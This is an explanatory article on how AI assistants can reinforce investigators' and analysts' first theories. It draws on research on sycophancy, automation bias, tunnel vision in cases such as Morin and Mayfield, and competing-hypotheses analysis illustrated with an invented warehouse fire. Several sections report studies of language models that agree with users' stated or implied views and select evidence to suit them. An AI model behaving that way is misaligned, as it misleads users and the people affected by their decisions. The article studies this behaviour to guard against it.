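# How AI assistants can reinforce a first theory in investigations, intelligence analysis and official decisions

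## How an assistant can reinforce a working hypothesis

Detectives, intelligence analysts, prosecutors and benefits caseworkers usually settle early on a working hypothesis, the explanation of a case that they currently favour, and then gather evidence that bears on it. Some now do part of this work with assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini, which are built on large language models (LLMs) and can search a file, summarise it and draft a report from it. These assistants can also make users more confident in their first explanation than the evidence justifies, even when everything the assistants write is true.

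In an invented case, someone has burned down a warehouse, and the detective in charge suspects a former employee. According to the file, the firm dismissed him a month before the fire, he sent his manager an angry message, he keeps a can of petrol in his shed, and his phone connected that night to the mast that serves the warehouse. The file also contains evidence that weakens the case against him. He lives three streets away, so his phone connects to that mast every night. The warehouse's owner had raised the insurance six weeks before the fire. A camera filmed an unknown van in the yard at two in the morning, and the suspect has never held a driving licence.

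The detective might ask an assistant to "summarise the evidence against this suspect". A competent answer would list the dismissal, the message, the petrol and the phone, each with its page number. If the detective instead asked "who could have done this, and what tells against each?", a competent answer would also cover the owner and the van's driver, and would mention the suspect's address and his lack of a licence. Both answers could be accurate, but a detective who read only the first would be thinking about an arrest instead of looking for the van, as the wider answer would have prompted.

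The phone record shows where the difference comes from. The value of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The suspect's phone would almost certainly have been on that mast whether he set the fire or was asleep at home, so the ratio is about 1 and the record should not affect anyone's view of his guilt. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, calls evidence diagnostic when it fits one hypothesis better than its rivals, and notes that someone who considers only one hypothesis cannot tell whether the evidence is diagnostic. Someone who asks for the evidence against one man is asking only how probable that evidence is if he is guilty, which is half of the ratio.

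*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) also documents LLMs whose own conclusions change with how a problem is presented, even when the data stay the same. Models have no careers or reputations to protect, so pressure on the analyst cannot be the only cause of unstable analysis.

### The main terms

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Nickerson uses the term mainly for people who do this unwittingly. A prosecutor arguing for a conviction, by contrast, builds a one-sided case on purpose, and everyone in the courtroom knows it. The list of evidence against the warehouse suspect is fine as a prosecutor's outline, but it misleads a detective who takes it for a full account of the case. The bias also occurs in people with no stake in the answer.

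Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that fit what the user believes or wants, at the expense of accuracy. Researchers apply the term to a wide range of behaviour. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found 44 that dealt with models openly giving in to users on checkable claims. Only 16 dealt with subtler behaviour on matters of judgement, such as selecting evidence or omitting alternatives in ways that favour the user's leaning. This subtler behaviour would matter most in the warehouse case. A good score on one test gives little assurance here, because Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least sycophantic on another.

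Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes a simulated flight task in which students had a computer aid that they knew to be fallible and gauges that they knew to be accurate. The aid gave six prompts that the other instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid. Students with the aid still performed better overall than those without it.

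Citations can make people more likely to accept an AI assistant's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians whose own answer was right resisted an LLM's wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, and 35% of the time when it had one. Citations also made physicians more likely to accept correct advice (77% with a citation, 34% without). The page numbers in the warehouse summary could have the same effect on a detective.

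Sometimes the machine supplies the theory. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, recounts the arrest of Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025, after a face-recognition program, not a language model, had linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. She stayed in jail until 24 December, although she had proof that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The police took their suspect from the program, whereas in the warehouse case the detective supplies the theory and the assistant repeats it with page citations. Theழrelevant habit there is selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already thinks. If the assistant mentioned the van, a detective who adheres selectively might not listen, while one prone to automation bias at least might.

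An assistant is confirmation-amplifying if its output raises the user's confidence in their working hypothesis by more than the evidence warrants. This can happen even if the model is not sycophantic and the user is not biased. An assistant that leaves a detective nearly certain of a suspect's guilt is not confirmation-amplifying if the evidence against the suspect is overwhelming.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, distinguish hallucinations, which introduce falsehoods, from answers that distort the picture by favouring what the user already believes. Both problems can occur in one case, as they did when West Midlands Police relied on a football match that Copilot had invented, but they need different checks. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, cites a system with 96% citation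 accuracy and argues that a 4% error rate is too high for evidence that the other side will challenge in court. Even a perfect score would not reveal evidence that the answer left out, because citation checks cover only what the answer includes.

Demographic bias is a separate problem. Du (2025) observes in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* that research on AI bias has focused much more on race and gender than on confirmation bias. A standard test for demographic bias is to change the suspect's name or ethnicity and see whether the answer changes. An assistant could pass that test by building an equally one-sided case against anyone named as the suspect. The two problems compound when prejudice picks the first suspect and the assistant then strengthens the suspicion.

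### Wason's task and positive tests

In the classic demonstration of untested hypotheses, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the triple obeyed a simple rule. To find the rule, they wrote down triples of their own, and Wason told them each time whether the numbers conformed. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most students thought of something like "increasing by two", tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, heard that these conformed, and announced their guess. Six students got the rule right at the first announcement and 22 got it wrong. Those who were right had tried eight triples on average before announcing a rule, compared with fewer than four for those who were wrong.

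A triple such as 8, 10, 12 is a positive test, one that looks for what should be found if the working hypothesis is true. Klayman and Ha (1987) showed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that positive tests are not always a mistake. In Wason's task, a positive test of "increasing by two" cannot fail, because every triple that increases by two also fits the hidden rule, "increasing numbers". If the hidden rule had been "three even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would have failed.

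They also worked out when positive tests are the better choice. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property of interest, and suppose the hypothesis picks out roughly the same share. A positive test is then (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative test to refute the hypothesis. For a disease that affects one person in a hundred, that ratio is 99. Checking whether someone in the supposed risk group is healthy is therefore far more likely to expose a wrong theory than checking whether someone outside it is sick.

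A criminal case concerns one event, so the arithmetic does not apply directly, but the advice to choose the test most likely to prove you wrong still applies. Comparing the suspect with the figures on the yard camera is a positive test that could fail, so it is more useful than checking whether his phone was on the local mast, which it would be anyway given where he lives.

Klayman and Ha also describe a variant of the task, by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, in which participants succeeded much more often. The experimenters sorted triples into two kinds, DAX and MED, instead of "conforms" and "does not conform". Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they now had two rules to find and ran positive tests of each, which made the answer easier to reach. Asking who could have set the fire has a similar advantage, because the owner and the van's driver now each get positive tests.

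### Why models tend to agree

Developers commonly train assistants on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the assistant until its answers score well with that model. If raters prefer answers that tell them they are right, the assistant learns to give such answers.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences and found that matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. They also tested five assistants of the time. In one test that bears closely on casework, the researchers attributed famous poems to the wrong poets and asked for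 an analysis. The assistants could name the right poet when asked directly, but they often used the wrong name in their analysis without correcting it.

In later work, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that light training of this kind increases agreement with a false belief when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The increase is also proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of the model's answers that agreed before the training, so training barely changes a model that already almost always agrees or almost always corrects. Such consistency seems least likely when a case file is ambiguous, so the increase could be larger there.

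Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, then found that the raters' preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where the user was right. Preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones by a net 10.6 points in one dataset and by only 1.5 in another. The largest effect across 14 models came after training, when placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Human ratings seem to contribute to inappropriate agreement, but probably less than the early account suggested.

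### Three routes to the same harm

The most familiar way an assistant reinforces a hypothesis is by agreeing with it. A detective doesn't have to state a suspicion for this to happen because, as Shapira and colleagues note, the framing of a question can imply the user's stance. Du gives the example of a user who asks how a hidden organisation secretly orchestrated some event. A model that continues from the premise will explain how. Its explanation then becomes part of the context for the next answer, which makes the premise harder to dislodge as the conversation goes on. Du proposes this mechanism as worth investigating but does not measure it.

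A model may also lean towards the most common outcome in its training text, whoever is asking. This might explain the lean towards prosecution that researchers have found in tests on police files. It would distort answers to a defence lawyer as much as answers to a detective, but the lawyer would notice because the answers would contradict the lawyer's own view of the case.

The model may also reinforce a hypothesis by doing exactly what the user asked. Batista and Griffiths cite research on search engines in which people searched for "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would have served them better, got results to match, and did not recognise that their search was one-sided. The request for evidence against the warehouse suspect is one-sided in the same way. Answering it as written can be reasonable, since a detective preparing a warrant application may need that list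 and not a discussion of rival theories. But someone still has to ask the wider question at some point, and a fluent answer to the narrow one makes that easier to forget.

These routes need different tests. A researcher can detect agreement by keeping the file fixed and changing the suspicion that the user states. The researcher can detect a default tilt by removing the suspicion and seeing which way the answers lean. To measure the effect of a narrow question, the researcher has to change the question and look for what the answer leaves out. A developer could remove all sycophancy from a model without fixing the problem of narrow questions.

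### Where an assistant touches a case

According to the survey of open-source intelligence and cyber investigations, LLMs appeal to investigators because they can extract facts from mixed documents, map relationships, find patterns across sources and write reports. Investigators use these abilities at different stages of a case, and the first theory can influence the work at any of them.

| Stage | What the assistant does | What can go wrong in the warehouse case |
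|---|---|---|
| Question | Turns a request into a task | The request names one suspect |
| Retrieval | Picks out pages or searches other sources | A search for the suspect's name misses the van |
| Summary | Condenses what the search returned | The phone record stays in and the home address drops out |
| Inference | Connects facts and weighs explanations | The phone record becomes evidence that he was at the fire |
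| Draft | Writes the report or application | "Could have been there" becomes "was there" |
| Review | Checks the draft | Every sentence about the suspect matches its page, so the draft passes |

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes bias in how a model interprets evidence from bias in how it selects evidence, and notes that earlier studies of LLMs dealt mainly with interpretation. The distinction matters for anyone who relies on review to catch mistakes. A reviewer who sees only the draft and its cited pages can correct a bad inference from the phone record if one of those pages gives the suspect's address, but has no reason to ask about a van that none of them mention.

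## Tunnel vision in wrongful convictions

Investigators overlooked evidence like the van long before they had AI assistants. Lawyers call it tunnel vision when confirmation bias and institutional pressure together narrow a case to one suspect or explanation. Most of what researchers know about it comes from reviews of wrongful convictions and experiments in which people work through a case file.

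In *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, which later researchers often cite, Findley and Scott (2006) argue that detectives and prosecutors have the same cognitive biases as everyone else, but also work under heavy caseloads and public pressure to make an arrest. This leaves them little time for a second theory and little reward for finding one. Findley and Scott add that the justice system sometimes openly demands or teaches tunnel vision through its rules.

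They propose reforming two American legal doctrines that can compound a narrow investigation. Under the direct connection doctrine, the defence may not suggest that someone else committed the crime without evidence directly connecting that person to it. Under the harmless error doctrine, appeal judges can uphold a conviction despite a mistake at trial if they think the mistake made no difference. If the police looked at only one man, the defence will struggle to connect anyone else to the crime, and the appeal judges will see a file in which everything points to him.

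Ordinary procedure also narrows the evidence that prosecutors see. According to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Understanding Tunnel Vision*, prosecutors typically receive a developed case with plenty of evidence against the accused, but not usually evidence that might implicate other suspects or that conflicts with the investigator's theory. Even a prosecutor who reads the whole file carefully can therefore be unaware that the police had another lead.

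### What recurs in failed investigations

Rossmo and Pollock (2018), in *Case Deconstruction of Criminal Investigative Failures*, tried to count the causes of failed investigations. They began with 275 cases in which the police had either failed to solve a crime they should have solved or "solved" it wrongly. They scored each case from 0 to 5 on how much information was available and on how far people agreed that the investigation had failed, then kept the 50 with the highest scores. Of these, 43 were wrongful convictions and 45 involved murders. Two researchers, at least one of them an experienced major-crime investigator, studied each case, listed the causes and mapped which had contributed to which.

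They found 363 causes, about seven per case. Confirmation bias came up 37 times, more than anything else, followed by tunnel vision (24), media attention to a high-profile crime (23) and poor supervision (22). On the maps, confirmation bias had 122 links to other causes, more than twice as many as any other cause. A common sequence began with a horrible murder that drew heavy press coverage. Detectives then judged too quickly, investigated a person instead of the crime, and misread the evidence.

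Investigators failed to properly assess the reliability of some evidence in 92% of the cases, and failed to collect evidence they needed in 58%. This suggests that most of these investigations went wrong in how they handled evidence the police already had. But the 58% figure is probably too low, because missing evidence is harder for a reviewer to spot than misjudged evidence, and a witness whom nobody interviewed may not appear in the file at all.

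The results also complicate the argument about caseloads. Rossmo and Pollock found resource or budget problems in none of the 46 wrongful arrests and convictions, only in cases where the police had ignored a crime or failed to arrest someone. However, murders get more detectives and money than most crimes. Overwork may matter much more in shoplifting cases, where mistakes don't lead to public inquiries.

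These counts do not measure risk, because the researchers chose only cases that had failed. A detective who fixes early on the right person may reason the same way, but nobody reviews that case for bias. Rossmo and Pollock acknowledge that, without studies of successful investigations, no one knows how often the same facts lead to a good result. They also say that researchers have never defined tunnel vision precisely enough to study it well. The people coding the cases knew how each had ended, which made it easier to see a mistake as bias.

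### The conviction of Guy Paul Morin

On 3 October 1984, nine-year-old Christine Jessop disappeared from her home in Queensville, north of Toronto. Walkers found her body 56 kilometres away on 31 December. The police charged her next-door neighbour, Guy Paul Morin, a 25-year-old furniture sander with no criminal record. He was acquitted in 1986, but the appeal court ordered a new trial. He was convicted of first-degree murder on 30 July 1992, according to the timeline in *Guy Paul Morin* by Innocence Canada, a group that grew out of the campaign to free him. DNA evidence cleared him in January 1995.

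Ontario's government then appointed Fred Kaufman, a former appeal judge, to find out what had gone wrong. He heard 120 witnesses over 146 days. The *Executive Summary* of the Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin sets out his findings in enough detail for readers to follow how the case against Morin grew.

Morin came under suspicion on 14 February 1985, when Christine's mother and brother told detectives Bernie Fitzpatrick and John Shephard that their neighbour was a "weird-type guy" who played the clarinet. Five days later, Shephard's notes referred to "suspect Morin". The detectives interviewed him on 22 February and thought some of his remarks were odd. For example, he said the body had been found across the Ravenshoe Road, a name neither detective knew but local people used for a paved road just north of the town. Kaufman found that Morin had said nothing that amounted to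 an admission or that only the killer could have known. He accepted that detectives may follow a hunch, but concluded that these two had already fixed on Morin, perhaps without realising how firmly.

The main obstacle to their theory was timing. Morin's time card showed that he had left work at 3:32 pm, and the detectives took 42 minutes to drive the route, so he could not have been home before 4:14. Christine's mother, Janet, and her brother, Ken, had told the police that they got home at 4:10 and that Christine was not there. If they were right, Morin had no opportunity to take her.

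The detectives then went to see Ken's dentist, whom he and his mother had visited that afternoon. The dentist and his receptionist said that the two had left at 4:20, and the drive home took 14 minutes. By those times, the Jessops would have got home at about 4:34, leaving Morin up to 20 minutes alone with Christine. This was real evidence, and Kaufman allowed that the later time might be correct, but he objected to what the detectives did next.

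On 6 March the detectives spent two and a half hours with Janet and Ken Jessop. They told the Jessops that their times were wrong and suggested that the kitchen clock Janet had relied on might have been slow, although the detectives did not believe this themselves. They kept no detailed notes, but recorded afterwards that the family had arrived at around 4:35. Janet later testified that she had thrown the clock away because it kept bad time. This was untrue, as a television re-enactment had shown it still hanging in the house. The file now contained two sources for the later time, the dentist's office and the family, but they were not independent, because the family's new time had come from the dentist's office through the detectives.

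The arrest depended largely on hair and fibres. Ontario's Centre of Forensic Sciences had a dark hair, presumably the killer's, from Christine's necklace. An analyst there hastily compared it with Morin's hair while the detectives watched, and left them believing that the comparison was important evidence against him. They arrested him on 22 April. Before the second trial, an analysis showed that two of Christine's classmates also had hair similar to the one on the necklace. Such a match has a low likelihood ratio because an innocent neighbour could easily have hair like that, and Kaufman concluded that the comparison had little or no value as proof.

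The fibre evidence had a similar weakness. The laboratory examined many thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of fibres and found several from Morin's car or home that resembled fibres from the place where the body lay. Among that many fibres, some are likely to look alike by chance. Kaufman found that the similarities proved nothing. He also found that the laboratory had contaminated the fibres, and that two of its scientists had known this before the first trial and told neither the police nor the lawyers.

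Other evidence pointed away from Morin. An FBI specialist's psychological profile of the killer did not closely resemble him. Shephard told the inquiry that if the profile had described the killer as a woman, the investigators would probably have "looked in the other direction". Hoping to unsettle Morin, the police published a version of the profile after removing or changing the parts that did not fit him. Officers had also found a cigarette butt near the body, and Morin did not smoke. At the first trial the prosecution suggested, in good faith, that a constable on duty had left it. The constable later worked out that his colleagues had found the butt before he arrived, and that it was not his brand. As Kaufman says, the butt may have had nothing to do with the killer, but nobody had checked the convenient first explanation.

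More evidence against Morin emerged after his arrest. Two inmates who badly wanted to get out of jail said that he had confessed to one of them and the other had overheard it. Prosecutors played down records they had showing that both men had diagnosed tendencies to lie. At the second trial, a police dog handler testified that his dog had picked up Christine's scent at Morin's car in 1984, although his detailed notes from that night did not mention the car. Janet Jessop now remembered hearing Morin scream for help on the evening of the funeral. Kaufman found that several witnesses had absorbed things other people told them, often without realising it.

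Even the defence's evidence strengthened the prosecutors' belief that Morin was guilty. At the first trial, his lawyers had argued as a fallback that, if he had killed Christine, he was insane at the time. The psychiatric experts had assumed that he killed her, so their opinions were not evidence that he had. The prosecutors nevertheless took the argument as confirmation of his guilt, which Kaufman thought understandable.

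The lead prosecutor at the second trial eventually accepted that Morin was innocent, but told the inquiry that he still believed the inmate's story about the confession. In 2020 Toronto police announced that the DNA belonged to Calvin Hoover, who had known the Jessop family and died in 2015.

Kaufman knew from the start that Morin was innocent, and he recognised that this made the remarks in the first interview look more harmless than they might have seemed in 1985. Some of his criticisms would stand even if Morin had been guilty. Detectives should not tell witnesses that their memory is wrong or suggest an explanation they do not believe, and they should keep notes of the conversation. A general verdict that the police should have looked elsewhere would depend much more on hindsight.

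### When examiners know the expected answer

The detectives were in the room when the analyst compared the hairs. Examiners can also influence one another, as FBI examiners did in the case of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly 200 people in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI. The FBI's computer search produced a list of similar prints that included Mayfield's. One examiner declared a match, and two others who knew of that decision agreed.

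In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its result. In May it arrested Mayfield and held him for two weeks. An independent, court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI. The Spanish police then matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that after the FBI examiners noticed some real similarities, they began to see details in the blurred print that were present only in Mayfield's clear one.

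Four examiners reached the same wrong answer, but the last three had heard it before making their own comparisons. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would have been. Similarly, the Jessops' revised time added little to what the dentist had said.

*The forensic confirmation bias* (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013) uses the Mayfield error to introduce a review of research on how expectations affect forensic work. In one experiment it describes, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, in real casework. The researchers told them the prints were from the Mayfield error. Only one of the five still called their pair a match.

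Five people are too few to show how common such reversals are, and a famous mistake is an unusually strong hint. The reviewers also describe a study that used more ordinary information. Six examiners re-examined prints from their own past cases after being told that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. This misleading context changed 17% of their earlier, correct judgements. That lower figure is probably a better guide to everyday casework, but it is still high for evidence that many jurors regard as conclusive.

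### Experiments with case files

An inquiry can establish what people did in one case, but it cannot rerun the case with open-minded detectives. Experimenters can come close by giving people the same case file under different conditions, although the files are shorter, the stakes are lower, and the participants are very often students rather than detectives.

In *A Recipe for Bias*, O'Brien (2009) used an unusually detailed file on a fictional murder, with ballistics reports, photographic line-ups and interviews with 22 witnesses. The early evidence pointed to Bill Briggs. The victim had fired him some months before, he had no alibi, and a shop clerk hesitantly identified him as a customer who had bought cigarettes nearby. Later pages cast doubt on his guilt. The shooting had probably happened an hour later than the police thought, the victim had cocaine in his bedroom, his nephew gambled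 and stood to inherit a fortune, and a stranger had tried to pawn goods like those missing from the house.

In the first experiment, 123 students read the file, and all of them said halfway through who they thought had done it. O'Brien told one group that they would record a short argument to persuade a jury of their position, and that others would rate how persuasive it was. She told another group that an interviewer would check whether they had followed good investigative procedure, and a third that their conclusions would be compared with the real outcome. A control group received no such instructions.

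The students who expected to persuade others became more committed to Briggs's guilt than the control group. They read ambiguous evidence as pointing to him, wanted the police to pursue more leads about him, and changed their general opinions to suit the case, such as how far to trust a witness who picks someone from a line-up. O'Brien had asked them to argue for whatever they believed, not specifically for Briggs's guilt. A second experiment, with 96 paid participants, showed the same pattern on fewer measures.

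The other instructions made no difference in either experiment. Holding people to good procedure may still help, as earlier research had found. The instructions may have failed here because almost a third of the students given them in the first experiment did not expect the promised interview to take place, and nobody had taught the students what good procedure was. The finding about persuasion is more secure because it appeared twice, but O'Brien cautions that it comes from lay people and that prosecutors might differ.

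O'Brien also tested a remedy with the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises their results. Halfway through reading a police file, nearly everyone named the obvious suspect, and they still tended to suspect him at the end, although a stronger suspect had emerged in the second half. In a further experiment, asking people for reasons their suspect might be innocent reduced this bias. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) tested similar brief instructions for police investigations, including one to look for evidence that would prove a theory wrong. They report early improvements in reasoning, but do not yet know whether these lead to more accurate results.

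Experiments with police officers suggest that professional experience does not remove the problem. In *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin gave 60 Swedish officers 12 scenarios based on real cases. The officers had worked as criminal investigators for 14 years on average. They decided whether to apprehend the suspect in four scenarios, and were told a colleague's decision in another four and a prosecutor's in the remaining four. They then prepared interrogation questions and judged how much to trust the suspect's denial or confession.

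Overall, officers prepared questions that presumed guilt more strongly when the suspect had been apprehended, and they trusted that suspect less. This difference is hard to interpret when officers decided for themselves whether to apprehend the suspect, because they may have apprehended those they saw the strongest evidence against. The scenarios in which someone else decided avoid that problem. The researchers rotated those decisions across the same cases, so the evidence was no stronger against suspects in custody than against those at liberty.

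The officers' questions can then make a suspect seem guiltier. In earlier experiments that Lidén and colleagues review, interviewers who expected a suspect to be guilty asked more accusing questions, which made the suspects seem more nervous and defensive. The effect was larger for innocent suspects than for guilty ones. An interviewer could take the suspect's behaviour as support for the original suspicion, without noticing that the questions had helped to cause it.

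The Swedish psychologists Karl Ask and Pär Anders Granhag found that police officers judged a witness less reliable when the witness contradicted the main suspicion than when the witness supported it. Lidén and colleagues cite Ask and Granhag's work as evidence that time pressure and police culture can make investigators more selective about evidence. If time pressure has this effect, overwork could contribute to wrongful convictions, even though Rossmo and Pollock did not find it in the murder cases they studied.

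Prosecutors may be better at keeping an open mind, at least at first. In *From devil's advocate to crime fighter* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2019), Swedish prosecutors assessed cases in a reasonably balanced way before and during the decision to charge, but looked more for confirmation of guilt afterwards. A comparison group of 60 law and psychology students leaned towards the guilt of arrested suspects throughout, so students may be a poor stand-in for prosecutors early in a case. The change after charging fits O'Brien's argument, since a prosecutor who has charged someone has taken a public position and has to persuade a court of it.

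### Where an assistant could make a difference

Better search could have helped in the Morin case. York Regional Police, who handled Christine's disappearance, could not use their index to list all the sightings of her. They took 12 days to follow up a report of a man who seemed to be keeping a child in a car by force. The Durham police, who took over when Christine's body was found in their region, had a computer index. According to the Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin, it could find every report that contained a given name, word or licence number. An assistant could do more, such as listing every sighting that nobody had followed up. But Durham's detectives fixed on Morin even though they had the better index.

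An assistant could also compare what witnesses said at different times. It might have pointed out that the dog handler's notes did not mention Morin's car, or that the slow clock first appeared in the file after the detectives' visit. It could not have recovered what the detectives said on 6 March, because they did not write it down. If an assistant had been given only their report and asked when the Jessops got home, it might well have answered 4:35 and cited both the family and the dentist, which would have made that time seem better supported than it was.

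Drafting software could lead prosecutors to pass on the same gaps faster. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) describes companies that sell prosecutors software for drafting charges, promising to turn a day's work into an hour. That is appealing in the United States, where prosecutors' offices added only about 5% more staff between 2005 and 2020 and incoming cases have recently been rising by about 5% a year. If the police file leaves out another suspect, a draft based on it will too. Faster drafting could also bring forward the decision to charge, after which the Swedish prosecutors became less balanced.

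It is easier to get an independent second opinion from an AI assistant than from a colleague. Detectives in the same office hear each other's theories, while an assistant in a new session has only what its user gives it. If the user includes the working hypothesis and asks whether it holds up, the assistant is in much the same position as the second FBI examiner. If the user supplies the evidence without the theory, the assistant could reach a different answer. Several answers from the same model are still not independent opinions, since the model could make the same mistake each time.

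Assistants can also list reasons why a suspect might be innocent, which takes them seconds and would take a tired detective much longer. But people in O'Brien and Ellsworth's experiment had to think of the reasons themselves, and that effort may be what reduced their bias. A detective who skims an assistant's list might benefit much less.

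## Analysis of competing hypotheses and how it has been tested

Intelligence agencies teach analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method that makes analysts look for rival explanations themselves. Analysts score each piece of evidence against every hypothesis and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) brought the method to a wide audience. He had written much of the book between 1978 and 1986 as articles for his CIA colleagues, drawing on research into how people judge incomplete and ambiguous information. His chapter on ACH contrasts it with the easier habit of listing evidence for the hypothesis the analyst already thinks most likely, which is the kind of list the warehouse detective first asked the assistant for.

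### The Iraq inquiries

At first, analysts could choose whether to use the method. That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies had stated in a joint assessment that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

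In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the agencies had shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. It found that analysts had read ambiguous evidence as confirming this and played down evidence against it, and that the agencies had not used their own procedures for challenging assumptions. A presidential commission added in March 2005 that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by asking for evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. When a search found nothing, they could attribute this to Iraqi concealment. But a search is more likely to find nothing if there are no weapons than if they are hidden, so each failed search should have counted at least slightly against the presumption.

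In a Defense Media Network article, the intelligence scholar James Wirtz argues that the agencies made the mistake because organisations, like individuals, settle on a dominant line of analysis and exclude the alternatives. Pressure from politicians does not seem to explain it. Wirtz argues that nobody pushed the agencies into their conclusion about weapons. Officials did press them for evidence that Saddam Hussein was working with al-Qaeda, but the agencies resisted.

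Congress responded in 2004 with a law that required structured analysis techniques in intelligence work, and Britain made similar reforms. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the US government's 2009 handbook for analysts calls ACH highly effective when there is a lot of data, but cites no evidence for this.

There was little evidence to cite. In 2006 the Federation of American Scientists reported that structured methods had shown significant advantages in an experiment by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) had interpreted the results of the same experiment as mixed, because ACH helped analysts solve only one of its two problems.

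### The eight steps

Heuer's procedure runs as follows.

1. Identify the possible hypotheses. Heuer recommends doing this in a group with different perspectives, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and an analyst who never thinks of the right answer cannot choose it.
2. List the significant evidence that bears on any of them.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Take one piece of evidence at a time and rate how well it fits each hypothesis before moving to the next row.
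4. Refine the matrix by removing evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well.
5. Draw tentative conclusions about how likely each hypothesis is, looking mainly at the evidence against it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if they were wrong or meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions, including how likely the other hypotheses are.
8. Name future observations that would show whether the conclusion needs to change.

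The third step contains the main remedy for confirmation bias, which is to work across the rows. Instead of working down a column to build a case for or against one suspect, the analyst compares how likely each fact would be if each suspect were guilty. A likelihood ratio expresses the same comparison.

Heuer gave no formula for the fifth step. Cheikes and colleagues, following him and other early teachers of the method, let people combine their ratings as they saw fit. Later training added arithmetic. In the version that Mandel and colleagues describe, analysts rate each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is judged the most likely, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

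### A matrix for the warehouse fire

The warehouse case has three obvious hypotheses: the former employee set the fire, the owner arranged it for the insurance, or a stranger did it. Suppose the detective also learns that the firm was making a good profit, which makes insurance fraud somewhat less likely. For each piece of evidence and each hypothesis, the table gives an ACH rating and, in brackets, an invented estimate of how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

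| Evidence | Former employee | Owner | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's phone was on the local mast | +1 (95%) | +1 (95%) | +1 (95%) |
| The employee had sent an angry message | +2 (50%) | 0 (10%) | 0 (10%) |
| The owner had raised the insurance | 0 (5%) | +2 (50%) | 0 (5%) |
| An unknown van was in the yard at 2 am | −2 (10%) | +1 (40%) | +2 (80%) |
| The firm was profitable | 0 (60%) | −1 (30%) | 0 (60%) |
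| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **0** |

The phone record is equally probable in all three columns, so the analyst discards it at the fourth step. The insurance and the van are the most diagnostic items. The higher insurance is ten times more probable if the owner arranged the fire than if anyone else set it. The van is eight times more probable if a stranger set the fire than if the employee did, because the employee has never held a driving licence. The message is five times more probable if the employee set the fire, and the firm's profits are only twice as probable under one hypothesis as under another.

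Counting inconsistencies ranks the stranger first, the owner second and the employee last. Multiplying likelihood ratios moves the owner ahead of the stranger. The ratios for the owner against the stranger, going down the table, are 1, 1, 10, ½ and ½, which multiply to 2.5 in the owner's favour. The same calculation makes the owner four times as well supported as the employee. If the detective had thought all three equally likely at first, the probabilities would now be about 61% for the owner, 24% for the stranger and 15% for the employee.

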